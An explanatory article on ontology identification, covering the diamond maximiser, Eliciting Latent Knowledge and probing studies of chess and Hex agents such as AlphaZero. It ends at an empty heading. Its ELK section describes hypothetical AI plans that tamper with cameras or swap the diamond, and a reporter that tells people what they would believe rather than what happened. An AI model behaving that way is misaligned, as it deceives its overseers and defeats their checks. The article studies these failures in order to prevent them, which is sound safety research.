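# Recovering human concepts from AlphaZero, MuZero and Dreamer: game and simulator agents as tests of ontology identification

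## The ontology identification problem and what a test of it needs

Ontology identification is the problem, in artificial intelligence (AI) safety, of finding what in an agent's representation corresponds to a given human concept, reliably enough that people can state goals or ask questions in terms of that concept. An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to represent its world, whether the agent is human or artificial. A person's ontology includes diamonds, rooms and chess pieces. A neural network's representation consists of long lists of numbers that have no labels after training.

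The problem is most acute for agents that plan. A planning agent compares possible futures as its own model represents them, so a goal stated in human words has to match something in that model. Games and simulators are well suited to studying this because the researcher knows the true state of the board or simulated world and can check any proposed match against it.

### The diamond maximiser

The standard thought experiment concerns an agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, uses diamond because the goal looks easy to define as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. But the programmers may be mistaken about what matter is ultimately made of, so their definition of carbon would rest on bad physics. Or they may know exactly what diamond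 is but be unable to find it in the agent's model.

Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They restrict the agent to models in which the universe consists of classical atoms, tag carbon with the number 6, and write a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) that counts the 6s bonded to four other 6s. This function works on every model the agent can consider. Then the agent's instruments pick up nuclear and quantum effects. The simplest permitted model that fits the new data is one in which a giant computer, built from classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's sensors. The agent goes on maximising diamond, but in the imagined universe that houses the computer. Arbital leaves open what it would then do. Whatever it did, its goal would no longer be tied to the diamonds the programmers had in mind.

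A sensible agent would presumably decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and offers no formula for it. Rebinding is difficult partly because it can involve a choice of values. For example, once the agent knows about neutrons, somebody has to decide whether carbon-14 counts. The same problem can arise without new physics, because an agent that finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds has also changed its ontology. Arbital expects that to happen much earlier.

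De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), an early mathematical treatment, considers an agent with an old model O₀, on which its programmers defined a utility function U, and a new model O₁ that fits the world better. The paper looks for a map φ from each state of O₁ to a probability distribution over the states of O₀, so that the agent can score new states with the old function, as U∘φ. It chooses φ so that each model can simulate the other. Translating a state into the other model, taking an action there and translating the result back should give an answer close to what the first model predicts directly. The two models should also agree, after translation, about what the sensors will show.

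De Blanc tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent's old model has four locations and its new model has five. The best map out of ten runs matched each end of the corridor to the same end in the old model and split the new middle location almost evenly (0.503 to 0.496) between the two old inner ones. The translated utility was 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as intended. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too computationally demanding for large ontologies. It also needs a complete list of the states in both models, which a trained neural network does not provide.

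### Direct translators and human simulators

Defining the goal on sensor readings would avoid the translation, since the sensors stay the same when the model changes, but an agent that wants pictures of diamonds can get them by taking over its own webcam. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) builds a later version of the problem around this danger. When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

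Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. A predictor network takes camera footage and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. A search procedure tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those sequences might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. If the predictor correctly forecasts the footage after such a swap, something in its internal calculations must reflect the swap. So the designers add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer.

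Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator reports what the predictor represents. If the predictor stores what is at each coordinate (x, y, z), the direct translator checks which coordinates hold the diamond and converts them into "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag". A human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to compute what a person would conclude. The two give the same answer in every simple case, so they have the same training loss. Only the direct translator would report a theft that leaves no visible trace. If the people labelling the data make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

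Christiano and colleagues considered a series of remedies and described a counterexample to each, though they left some open for further research. One remedy is to have a person stage the tampering and then label the result, since that person knows what happened. A reporter that reasons as well as possible within human concepts would match all those labels but still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. Another remedy is to penalise complicated reporters. However, a direct translator may become more complicated as the predictor grows, while the complexity of a human simulator depends only on the human's model, so with a large enough predictor the penalty selects the human simulator. They were most worried about messy mismatches, in which the agent's ontology is neither finer nor coarser than the human one and may contain little that a person would recognise as an abstraction.

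They also observed that labels based on the ground truth rather than human judgement would favour the direct translator. Nobody has such labels for the SmartVault's cleverest plans, but a short program can produce them for many concepts in a game. For example, it can compute whether White has the bishop pair in millions of positions that no person has looked at.

### Tic-tac-toe and the Game of Fifteen

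Two agents can play identically with quite different ontologies. In the Game of Fifteen, two players take turns to pick a number from 1 to 9, never one already taken, and the first to hold three numbers that sum to 15 wins. The University of Kentucky's *Game of Fifteen*, a set of teaching notes, proves that this is tic-tac-toe in disguise. Write the numbers in a magic square:

```
8  1  6
3  5  7
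4  9  2
```

Exactly eight triples of different numbers from 1 to 9 sum to 15, and they are the three rows, three columns and two diagonals of the square. Every winning line in one game is therefore a winning triple in the other.

Suppose the first player takes 5 and the second takes 1. The first player takes 8, which threatens to win with 2 (8 + 5 + 2), so the second player takes 2. The first player then takes 4, which threatens to win with either 6 (4 + 5 + 6) or 3 (8 + 3 + 4), and the second player can block only one. On the grid, the same moves are centre, top middle, top left, bottom right and bottom left, and the first player is about to complete either a diagonal or the left-hand column. Someone who saw only the moves, with each number or square replaced by a letter, could not tell whether a player was adding numbers or looking for lines.

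Their ontologies do show in the questions they can answer. "Are these two adjacent?" is easy for the grid player, and "is this even?" is easy for the number player. Evenness is simple to translate into the grid, since the even numbers occupy the four corners. Adjacency is harder to translate into numbers, because it does not depend only on the difference between them. 3 and 5 are side by side, while 6 and 8, which also differ by two, are at opposite ends of the top row. There is a correct rule, which is that two numbers share a side if exactly one of them is 1, 3, 7 or 9 and some third number completes a winning triple with them. An observer who did not already have the grid in mind would be unlikely to look for that rule in the number player's thinking.

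A change of rules would also distinguish the players. If the target became 16, the number player would need only a small adjustment, but the grid player would have to memorise a set of scattered shapes, because no three numbers that sum to 16 lie on a line. Even with a perfect match, the play would not determine which corner is the top left, because rotating or reflecting the square gives eight equally good labellings. The Kentucky notes use this symmetry to place 1 and 3.

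A translation has to exist under some conditions. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, considered two agents that make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. They called a hidden variable a natural latent if X₁ and X₂ are independent of each other once its value is known, and each of them alone is enough to determine that value. Their example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, which can be determined from any large chunk of the gas and is the only thing distant chunks have in common. They proved that a natural latent in one agent's model is a function of whatever hidden variable the other agent uses to explain the same observables, and that no weaker condition guarantees this without further assumptions. The theorem also holds approximately. It is of limited help with a real network, because the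 function may be very complicated and many useful concepts do not meet the conditions. For instance, whether White still has both bishops often can't be determined from one half of the chessboard.

### The parts of a planning agent

The agents in this field share a basic layout. An encoder turns the current observation into a latent state s, a vector of activations that represents the situation. A dynamics function takes a latent state and an action a and returns the next latent state, s′ = g(s, a). A policy head reads the latent state and outputs a probability for each move, while a value head outputs the expected result. A search procedure can combine these parts to compare possible futures. This is usually Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which uses the policy and value estimates to choose which future moves to explore. The SmartVault has much the same structure, with its predictor serving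 as both the encoder and the dynamics function.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, has the rules of the game built in, so its search steps through real positions and its network supplies the encoder and the two heads. MuZero, its successor, also learns the dynamics, and its latent states are trained to predict only reward, value and policy. Dreamer, a family of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learns the dynamics too, but its latent states are also trained to reconstruct the observations. It trains its policy on imagined futures instead of using a tree search.

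These differences matter for ontology identification because they determine how much of an agent's predictions a researcher can read. Anyone who plays chess can read the positions that AlphaZero's search visits, and only the network's assessment of them is opaque. MuZero's predicted futures are vectors of activations. Dreamer's are too, but it can decode them into images. This puts the researcher in roughly the same position as the SmartVault's owners, who could see the predicted footage but could not directly see what the latent state represented.

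### Probes, controls and interventions

The basic tool for looking inside such a network is the probe, a small model that a researcher trains to predict a concept's value from the network's frozen activations. To probe for the bishop pair, the researcher feeds the network many positions, records the activations z at some layer, and has a program label each position. A linear probe computes w·z + b, and training adjusts only w and b. If the probe predicts accurately on positions it was not trained on, the concept is decodable. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the method's popularity to studies of language, many of them from 2016 to 2019, in which researchers tested whether they could extract properties such as syntactic category or sentence length from a layer's activations.

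High probe accuracy does not by itself show that the network has learned a concept. The input to a chess network already contains the whole board, so a sufficiently powerful probe could work out the bishop pair from the input alone. A control shows how well the probe does without what the network has learned. The researcher can train the same probe on the raw input, or on a copy of the network with random weights. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) also describes control tasks, whose labels a probe can get right only by memorising them. A probe that does well on such a task is so powerful that its success on the real concept is weak evidence about the network.

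*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) contains a good example of an uninformative score. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images, to tell navigation problems from logic problems, with 250 samples of each. Accuracy was 100% at all 32 layers. The two sets of problems use different words, "left" and "forward" in one and "True" and "and" in the other, so any sufficiently expressive probe can separate them at any depth. For a narrower test, which read the activations along one chosen direction, they added a control of 22 probes on random directions.

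Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the activations correlate with the concept. To learn whether the network uses the information, the researcher has to change the activations and observe the output. Activation patching replaces part of the activations with those from a different input. Steering pushes the activations in a chosen direction to strengthen or weaken a concept. The network causally uses a concept if changing the concept's representation changes the output in the expected way.

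Probe accuracy can be a poor guide to which activations a network uses, as *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found in image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations at the objects' locations flipped the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the activations at those locations, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

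An intervention must be complete, changing every representation of the concept, and selective, changing nothing else, a requirement that *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) takes from earlier work. Suppose a researcher erases the bishop pair from a chess network's activations. If the erasure also scrambles information about the pawn structure, a change in the network's move is no evidence that it was using the bishop pair. An unchanged move is no evidence that the network ignores the bishop pair if a second copy of that information survived.

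### Four questions for a test

Claims that a network "represents" a concept often blur whether the concept can be decoded from the network and whether the network causally uses it. A controlled probe tests whether the concept can be decoded, and an intervention tests whether it is used. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of networks that control robots, arranges such claims on a scale, from extracting a correlated signal up to steering the model by editing that signal.

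A test needs to check whether the match holds in unfamiliar situations. The direct translator and the human simulator agree on all the training data, so no test on similar data can separate them. In the robot study, a probe that should report the height of whichever object the instruction names might always report the red mug's coordinates, and ordinary test data might not expose the error. With a game, the researcher can construct positions that would never arise in normal play, and the rules still determine the correct label.

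Probes can test only for properties that somebody chose in advance, as *Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes, so a probe for the bishop pair cannot find a concept that chess players have never named. Sparse autoencoders are a common alternative that needs no labels. They break activations down into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. In the evaluations that *Decodability is Not Causality* reviews, these dictionaries can give weaker control over behaviour than dictionaries built with labels, and they do not consistently beat simpler probing methods. World models, which learn to predict how the latent state changes under the agent's actions, pose a further difficulty. According to *DSReg* (2026), a representation may contain the full state of the world and still spread every physical factor across a dense mixture of variables, with no loss in predictive performance.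 *DSReg* proposes a training method that it claims recovers the individual factors up to their order and sign. A simulator is a fair place to test such claims, because the researcher can withhold the true factors during the search and then check the result against them.

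## Human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network

AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and its training objective did not reward human-like moves or activations. This made it a harder test than the image classifiers and language models in which researchers had already found human concepts, because those networks had trained on material that people produced. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) searched its network for 209 concepts that chess players or chess programmers use. The team was mostly from DeepMind and Google and included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion. A revised journal version (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) changed some of the interpretations.

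The network has 20 layers, and each one outputs 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 activations. The input is a stack of 119 grids the size of the board. Most use ones and zeros to mark where each kind of piece stands in the current position and the seven before it. The rest record information such as castling rights. Each layer adds its result to the output of the layer below, so information about the position can pass through layers unchanged. The researchers trained the network for a million steps and examined saved copies, or checkpoints, from throughout training. They studied only the network, without the tree search it guides.

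### Concepts as functions of the board

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function c that takes the network's input z⁰ and returns a number. For the bishop pair, c(z⁰) is 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts have continuous values or whole-number values, such as the difference in pawns. The definition requires only that somebody can write the function down, so that a program can label the positions.

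Ninety-three concepts came from Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of a leading open-source chess engine. It scored positions with a hand-written function that added up terms such as material, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and space. Mobility, for example, depends on how many squares a side's pieces attack. King safety combines the number and type of pieces attacking the squares around the king with the shelter its pawns provide. Many terms have separate versions for White, for Black and for the difference between them, and for the middlegame and the endgame.

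The researchers wrote the other 116 concepts themselves. Most are narrower, such as whether a knight forks two more valuable pieces, whether a side can capture the enemy queen, and how many isolated pawns a side has.

### A sparse probe for the bishop pair

The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. After removing duplicates, McGrath and colleagues used up to 100,000 positions to train each probe and 30,000 to test it. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of "yes" and "no" positions, which left as few as 50,363 training positions for the rarest concept. They used the same positions for every checkpoint, so any change in a probe's score between checkpoints had to come from the network.

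They trained a separate probe for every combination of concept, layer and checkpoint. For a continuous concept they used a linear probe, w·z + b, and chose w and b to minimise

(1/N) Σₙ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ‖w‖₁

The first term is the average squared error over N positions. In the second, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and λ scales that sum. The preprint applies the same penalty to b. This L1 penalty pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, which keeps a probe with 16,384 weights from fitting chance patterns in the data and leaves it little capacity to compute a concept itself. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe passes w·z + b through σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which gives a number between 0 and 1.

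The score for a continuous concept is the coefficient of determination,

r² = 1 − Σ (c − ĉ)² / Σ (c − c̄)²

where ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the concept's average value. Suppose a concept has the values 0, 2 and 4 in three positions and the probe predicts 1, 2 and 3. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average add up to 8, so r² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts the score is twice the accuracy minus one, so that guessing scores 0 and an accuracy of 95% scores 0.9.

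The bishop pair shows how the penalty limits a probe. One grid in the input has a 1 wherever the side to move has a bishop. A probe could give all 64 squares of that grid a weight of 1 and set b to −1.5. The sum would be −0.5 with one bishop and 0.5 with two, so the probe would be right in every position except the rare ones where a pawn has promoted to a second bishop on the same colour. But with 64 non-zero weights and λ at 0.01, the smaller of the two values that the researchers tried for yes-or-no concepts, the penalty on w alone is 0.64, while a probe that always outputs one half has a squared error of only 0.25. The sparse probe therefore has to use less of the grid. It would do better on a layer that represented the same fact in a few activations.

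### Information that the input already holds

Since every concept is a function of the input, no layer can add information about a concept. This is the data processing inequality. If a network computes Z₁ from X and then Z₂ from Z₁, the mutual information between X and Z₂ can't exceed the mutual information between X and Z₁. McGrath and colleagues compare this to encrypting an image, which preserves the image's information content but hides what it shows.

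A layer can make information easier to extract, and a probe measures how accessible that information is. Whether White can capture the black queen depends on where the queen stands, where White's pieces stand and what lies between them, so no weighted sum of the separate piece grids gives the answer in general. If a linear probe can read the answer from layer 10, the first ten layers have already computed most of it, leaving only a weighted sum. The journal version connects this accessibility to predictive V-information, a measure of how much an observer with limited computing power can learn from a signal. For an observer restricted to linear functions, this measure is proportional to the r² of the best such function.

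The preprint uses two controls, a probe on the raw input and a probe trained to predict random numbers. The random-number probe scored zero everywhere. The journal version adds the untrained network, at step 0, as a baseline, because even random weights spread the input over many more dimensions, which can make a concept easier for a linear probe to detect.

### What became decodable, and when

The most striking result is that a probe on layer 10 predicted Stockfish's total score, which combines all its other terms, with an r² above 0.75 from 64,000 training steps onwards. An r² of 0.75 means that the probe's typical error is about half the standard deviation of the scores. The probe's accuracy was very low early in training, began to rise substantially only after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000.

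Many other concepts started to become decodable at around 32,000 steps. The network's opening play changed at about the same time. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the combined probability it gave to the four most familiar replies to 1. e4 rose from 20% to 80%.

In the trained network, accuracy typically rose through the early layers and then stayed flat after about layer 10. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the later layers either select moves or compute features outside their list of concepts. A later study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, extracts concepts without human labels, so it isn't limited to such a list.

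Mate threats were an exception to the plateau, with accuracy rising through the whole network. A mate threat exists when the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn. The researchers took the rising accuracy as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead. But a mate threat is a property of the current board, so a network might recognise it as a pattern without representing the position after the mating move. Later work on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, tested for look-ahead over several moves.

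Some concepts became harder to decode in later layers. A linear probe's accuracy in predicting Stockfish's scores for threats and material imbalance (a comparison of the two sides' combinations of pieces) peaked at an early layer and then fell sharply. By the last layer, the probe could no longer recover the imbalance score. The network may use these quantities in an intermediate step and then discard them, or re-encode them in a form that a linear probe can't read. Specific threats, such as the possible capture of a queen, remained easy to decode. The low accuracy for Stockfish's overall threat score therefore doesn't mean that the network ignores threats, since it may weigh them differently from Stockfish.

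Other concepts never became decodable. Probes for the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a side's only bishop had low accuracy even at their peak, and accuracy for a few concepts stayed near zero throughout. Pawn concepts were over-represented among these failures. The penalty may be partly responsible, because the board usually has more pawns than other pieces and a probe needs more weights to track them.

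McGrath and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second training run and found very similar patterns. Move preferences can still differ between runs. In the Ruy Lopez, two of four runs assigned about 90% probability to the Berlin defence (3... Nf6), while the other two assigned it less than 8% and strongly favoured 3... a6.

### Twelve positions with a capturable queen

The researchers examined the probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score from layer 10 at the end of training. They took the top 0.05% of squared errors, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of these, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture the black queen.

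They explain this by how the two engines search. Stockfish searches deeper when it reaches a sequence of captures, so its evaluation function does not have to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the next capture when it evaluates a position. A probe that reads the network's activations will then rate White higher than Stockfish's function does. The preprint calls such cases a "difference of opinion". The journal version presents the explanation as a hypothesis.

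The researchers tried this combination of concept, layer and checkpoint first, and they did not tune the cut-off. But the sample is tiny. The queen is also the most valuable piece a player can capture, so any evaluation that allows for captures would differ most from Stockfish's function in positions like these.

The case is useful for ontology identification because the probe's error came from a label that left out something important about the position, which the network's activations apparently reflected. A probe's error usually suggests that the network lacks the concept or that the probe is too weak to find it. This sparse linear probe did not reproduce the omission in Stockfish's label, unlike the SmartVault's human simulator, which copies its labellers' mistakes.

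### Confounders, pins and the choice of Stockfish

McGrath and colleagues raise several objections to their own method. The most basic is that the network may represent something that is only correlated with the human concept. Testing the probe on new positions shows that the association holds beyond the training set, but if the concept and its correlate occur together in human games generally, the probe can't show which one the network represents.

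An intervention would normally settle the matter, but chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. For example, a black queen might be pinned between its king and a white rook that could capture it. Moving the queen off the line to make "White can capture the queen" false would expose the king to the rook, making "Black is in check" true. Removing the rook instead would change the material balance. The researchers also considered editing the activations from which the probe reads the concept. This would test whether the network uses those activations, but it might push the network into a state that never arises in play, where its output could be meaningless.

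They also acknowledge that Stockfish is an arbitrary standard. Other engines and other versions of Stockfish score positions differently, and no grandmaster's judgement exactly matches Stockfish's evaluation function. Whether a file is open is a fact about the board, but a threat score combines facts about which pieces are under attack with a judgement of how much each attack matters, so a low r² could reflect a disagreement about either. There is also no r² value above which a concept definitely counts as represented.

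Because the probes are sparse, they can miss a concept that the network represents. Suppose the network had 64 activations, one per square, each high only when a queen on that square could be captured. Together they would perfectly represent whether a queen can be captured, but a sparse probe might give weight only to the squares where queens are most often captured and miss the rest.

### From decodable to used

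To test whether the network uses these concepts, the researchers tried to predict the value head's output from them. They fitted v̂ = tanh(w·c + b), where c is a list of concept values and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. When the list contained only the differences in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights were close to the piece values in chess manuals after 128,000 training steps. With Stockfish's broader terms, material was among the first concepts to matter. The weights on king safety, mobility and threats grew substantially only from 32,000 steps, when many of these concepts also became decodable. The imbalance score finished with almost no weight, which fits its disappearance from the last layer.

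Kramnik reached similar conclusions from 100 games between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, which he looked at before seeing the other results. In his view, the network had a crude grasp of material at 16,000 steps and a solid one at 32,000, then improved mainly in king safety. Both kinds of evidence link the concepts to the network's judgement, but neither shows that the network computes its evaluation from the activations a probe reads.

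*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) added direct tests of behaviour in a study of the board game Hex. Two players take turns filling cells on a grid of hexagons, and each tries to build a chain between two opposite edges. The study examined an AlphaZero agent for a 9×9 board at 21 checkpoints and covered nine concepts that players learn as patterns of cells. One is the bridge, in which two pieces of the same colour share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of the cells, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

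For each concept they generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some with its pieces scattered. As a control, they trained the same probe on boards whose cells they had all rearranged in the same way, which keeps the information but destroys the shapes that matter in Hex. The difference in accuracy between the original and rearranged boards, called selectivity, was high for patterns that would win the game at once and slightly lower for patterns whose benefit came later.

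They then built 100 boards per concept on which the agent would win if it used the pattern correctly and lose otherwise. For a bridge, the opponent fills one of the two cells and the agent has to reply in the other. By the end of training, the agent could use all the connecting patterns to win.

AlphaZero's performance on these tests began to improve about halfway through training, before the probes' accuracy did. The tree search found the right replies first, and the network then learned them because its policy head is trained to match the moves the search selects. So for a while the whole agent used a concept that probes could barely detect in its network. A negative result from probing the network alone does not rule out that the complete system uses the concept.

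The agent did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result whichever player fills them. Good players leave them alone, but in 25% of the tests the agent filled one. Probes also detected this concept less well. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent has no reason to avoid a wasted move when it does not change who wins. A very strong agent could plausibly lack a human concept for this reason, since people care about elegance and economy in a game and the agent's reward covers only the result.

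Their study also recovered adjacency, a more basic concept than the nine patterns. The Hex network receives the board as a flat list of cells, with no indication of which ones touch. The researchers compared the first-layer weights for different cells. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always neighbours on the board. Adjacency had a simple representation in this network, although it was hard to find in the number player's version of tic-tac-toe.

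The researchers point out that an agent could pass all the tests of connecting patterns just by blocking any chain that is about to win. They also acknowledge that they did not check whether the agent misplayed a pattern on the same boards where the network failed to represent it.

### Stockfish retrained without a concept

Stockfish has used a small neural network to evaluate positions since version 12, and for some time it also kept its old hand-written evaluation function. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) used this overlap to compare the two. It found that the network could detect certain threats without any search and that it judged king safety differently from the hand-written function. The first finding fits the explanation for AlphaZero's 12 queen positions, because it also suggests that a learned evaluation can account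 for threats that the hand-written one leaves to the search.

Pálsson and Björnsson's next study, *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), measured how much a concept matters to playing strength. They retrained Stockfish's network six times, each time leaving out every training position in which a particular concept was true. Each retrained version played 9,000 games against the normal one. The loss in playing strength is given in Elo points, the standard measure in chess, with a margin of error of three to four points. A loss of 31.6 points corresponds to scoring about 45.5% against the normal version.

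| Concept missing from the training data | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has the bishop pair | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

The researchers invented the last concept to be irrelevant, and the loss was not statistically significant. The others broadly follow what chess books teach. The network trained without any examples of a bishop-pair advantage also undervalued the second bishop, so the retraining had roughly the intended effect.

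They then probed the normal network for the same six concepts. Linear probe accuracy correlated with the Elo loss at 0.69. The bishop pair and the knight pair were almost equally decodable, although the bishop pair mattered about twice as much. Ranking the concepts by probe accuracy would have missed that difference.

The drop in probe accuracy between the normal network and the one trained without the concept predicted the Elo loss better, with a correlation of 0.92 when the probe was itself a small neural network. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network, a usual control, did not help. These correlations are rough because they cover only six concepts. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that removing positions may also have deprived the network of other knowledge. Because each comparison involves a newly trained network, it shows how useful the concept is for learning to play well,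 but not which activations in the original network affect its evaluation.

The imbalance and threat scores that faded in AlphaZero's later layers may still be present there in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The researchers in the same study saw this happen in an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, which they trained to reduce a chess position to 32 numbers. As training went on, a linear probe became worse at telling from those numbers whether White had a queen, while the reconstruction became more accurate on this point or was already perfect. The network computes the reconstruction from the 32 numbers alone, so they must have contained the information in a form that the probe could not read.

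### Chess probing in 2025

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of Leela Chess Zero, uses McGrath's concepts to measure the effect of each layer's preferred moves, which a probe on the layer's activations does not measure. It derives move probabilities from each layer and calculates how much a concept's value would change, on average, if the network played according to them. For instance, a layer has a preference for mobility if it gives higher probabilities to moves that increase mobility.

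The study also defends the continued use of Stockfish 8. The engine's developers removed the hand-written evaluation in 2023, so newer versions have no terms that people can read. The researchers use the terms to describe a position, so the terms need not be accurate measures of who is winning. This partly answers the worry that the standard is arbitrary, but Stockfish's term for king safety may still not match what players mean by king safety.

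Probes and interventions can also lead to different conclusions about the same chess network, as *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports for Leela, particularly about the opponent's future moves.

McGrath and colleagues used only positions from human games, so their results give little evidence about whether a match between a concept and the activations would hold in unfamiliar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) applies sparse and logistic probes to an 18-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 270 million parameters. The network plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but struggles at Chess960, which keeps the rules for moving the pieces but shuffles their starting squares. A bishop pair is defined the same way in both games, so a researcher can check whether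 a direction in the activations that marks it in ordinary chess still does so in Chess960.

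## Searching AlphaZero for chess concepts new to humans

McGrath and colleagues' probes needed labels, so they could find only concepts that somebody had already written down. Using a method that needs no labels, the team also found several patterns in AlphaZero's activations that people could interpret. But AlphaZero plays better than any person, so it may also rely on ideas that are new to people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for such ideas without using labels, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. A revised journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, followed in 2025.

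### What people know and what the machine knows

The researchers call human knowledge H and machine knowledge M. The overlap, M∩H, contains concepts such as the bishop pair, which both people and AlphaZero's network appear to represent. H−M is the knowledge that only people have, and M−H is the knowledge found only in the machine. Their example of M−H is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators.

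Kim (2023), one of the researchers, relates these regions to AI alignment in the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*. A value that people care about may lie in H−M, so the machine would have no matching concept. A machine's unexpected behaviour probably comes from M−H. Kim illustrates the gap with the Korean word *jeong*, which means an affection that is weaker than love, is never romantic and develops only with time. Explaining the word properly requires teaching the listener about Korean culture, and people may similarly have to learn something new before they can understand some of a machine's concepts.

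This reverses the usual direction of ontology identification, in which the SmartVault's owners start with a human concept, the diamond, and look for it in the predictor. Schut and colleagues start with something in the network and try to teach it to a person. Their direction matters for the SmartVault too, because a theft that relies on physics unknown to humans would involve concepts in M−H.

In their work, "superhuman knowledge" covers both knowledge that people lack altogether and new ways of reasoning with knowledge they already have. The second is a much weaker claim, since an unusual combination of familiar chess ideas would satisfy it.

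### Concept vectors from search trees

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and includes nothing irrelevant. They represent it as a vector v in the activations of one layer, with as few non-zero entries as possible. This assumes that the network represents concepts linearly, so the method can miss concepts represented in other ways. They look for concepts that give a player a reason for a whole sequence of moves, unlike the bishop pair, which is true or false of a single position.

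AlphaZero's tree search provides the raw material. The researchers compare the line that the search chooses from a given position with a rejected line that has a lower estimated value or fewer visits. If AlphaZero chose the line because it increases some concept, the concept should be stronger along the chosen line than along the rejected one. Let z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ be a layer's activations after t moves of each line. The problem is then to

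minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

where T is the length of the line. Minimising the norm ‖v‖₁, the same sum of absolute values that penalises a sparse probe, favours vectors with few non-zero entries. When a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. When a concept matters only to the side carrying out the plan, the researchers use every second position. They ignore pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

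The problem as stated has a useless solution, the zero vector, which satisfies every inequality and has the smallest possible norm. A worked example therefore needs a margin, such as requiring v·z⁺ₜ to exceed v·z⁻ₜ by at least 1. Suppose a layer has only three activations, which track White's material, piece activity and space.

| | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | (5, 3, 2) | (4, 2, 2) | (1, 1, 0) |
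| After move 2 | (3, 4, 3) | (5, 3, 2) | (−2, 1, 1) |

With the first move alone, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) fit equally well, so the preference could be for material or for activity. On the second move White gives up material, and (1, 0, 0) scores the chosen line two points below the rejected one. The vector (0, 1, 0) scores the chosen line one point higher on both moves, and no other vector with a norm of 1 or less meets both conditions, so the preference is for piece activity.

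To narrow the answer further, the researchers also compare the chosen line with rejected lines that branch off from it later, after its first move, its second and so on, up to five steps before its end. They hope this will remove noise and make it less likely that one vector mixes several concepts.

These comparisons cannot rule out a direction that simply encodes "this side is winning". AlphaZero chooses a line because it expects a better result from it, so such a direction could satisfy most of the inequalities in any position. It would be a real feature of the network, but it would teach a chess player nothing. A test on ordinary positions gives some protection, because almost any position would be an example of such a concept.

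### Checks on known concepts

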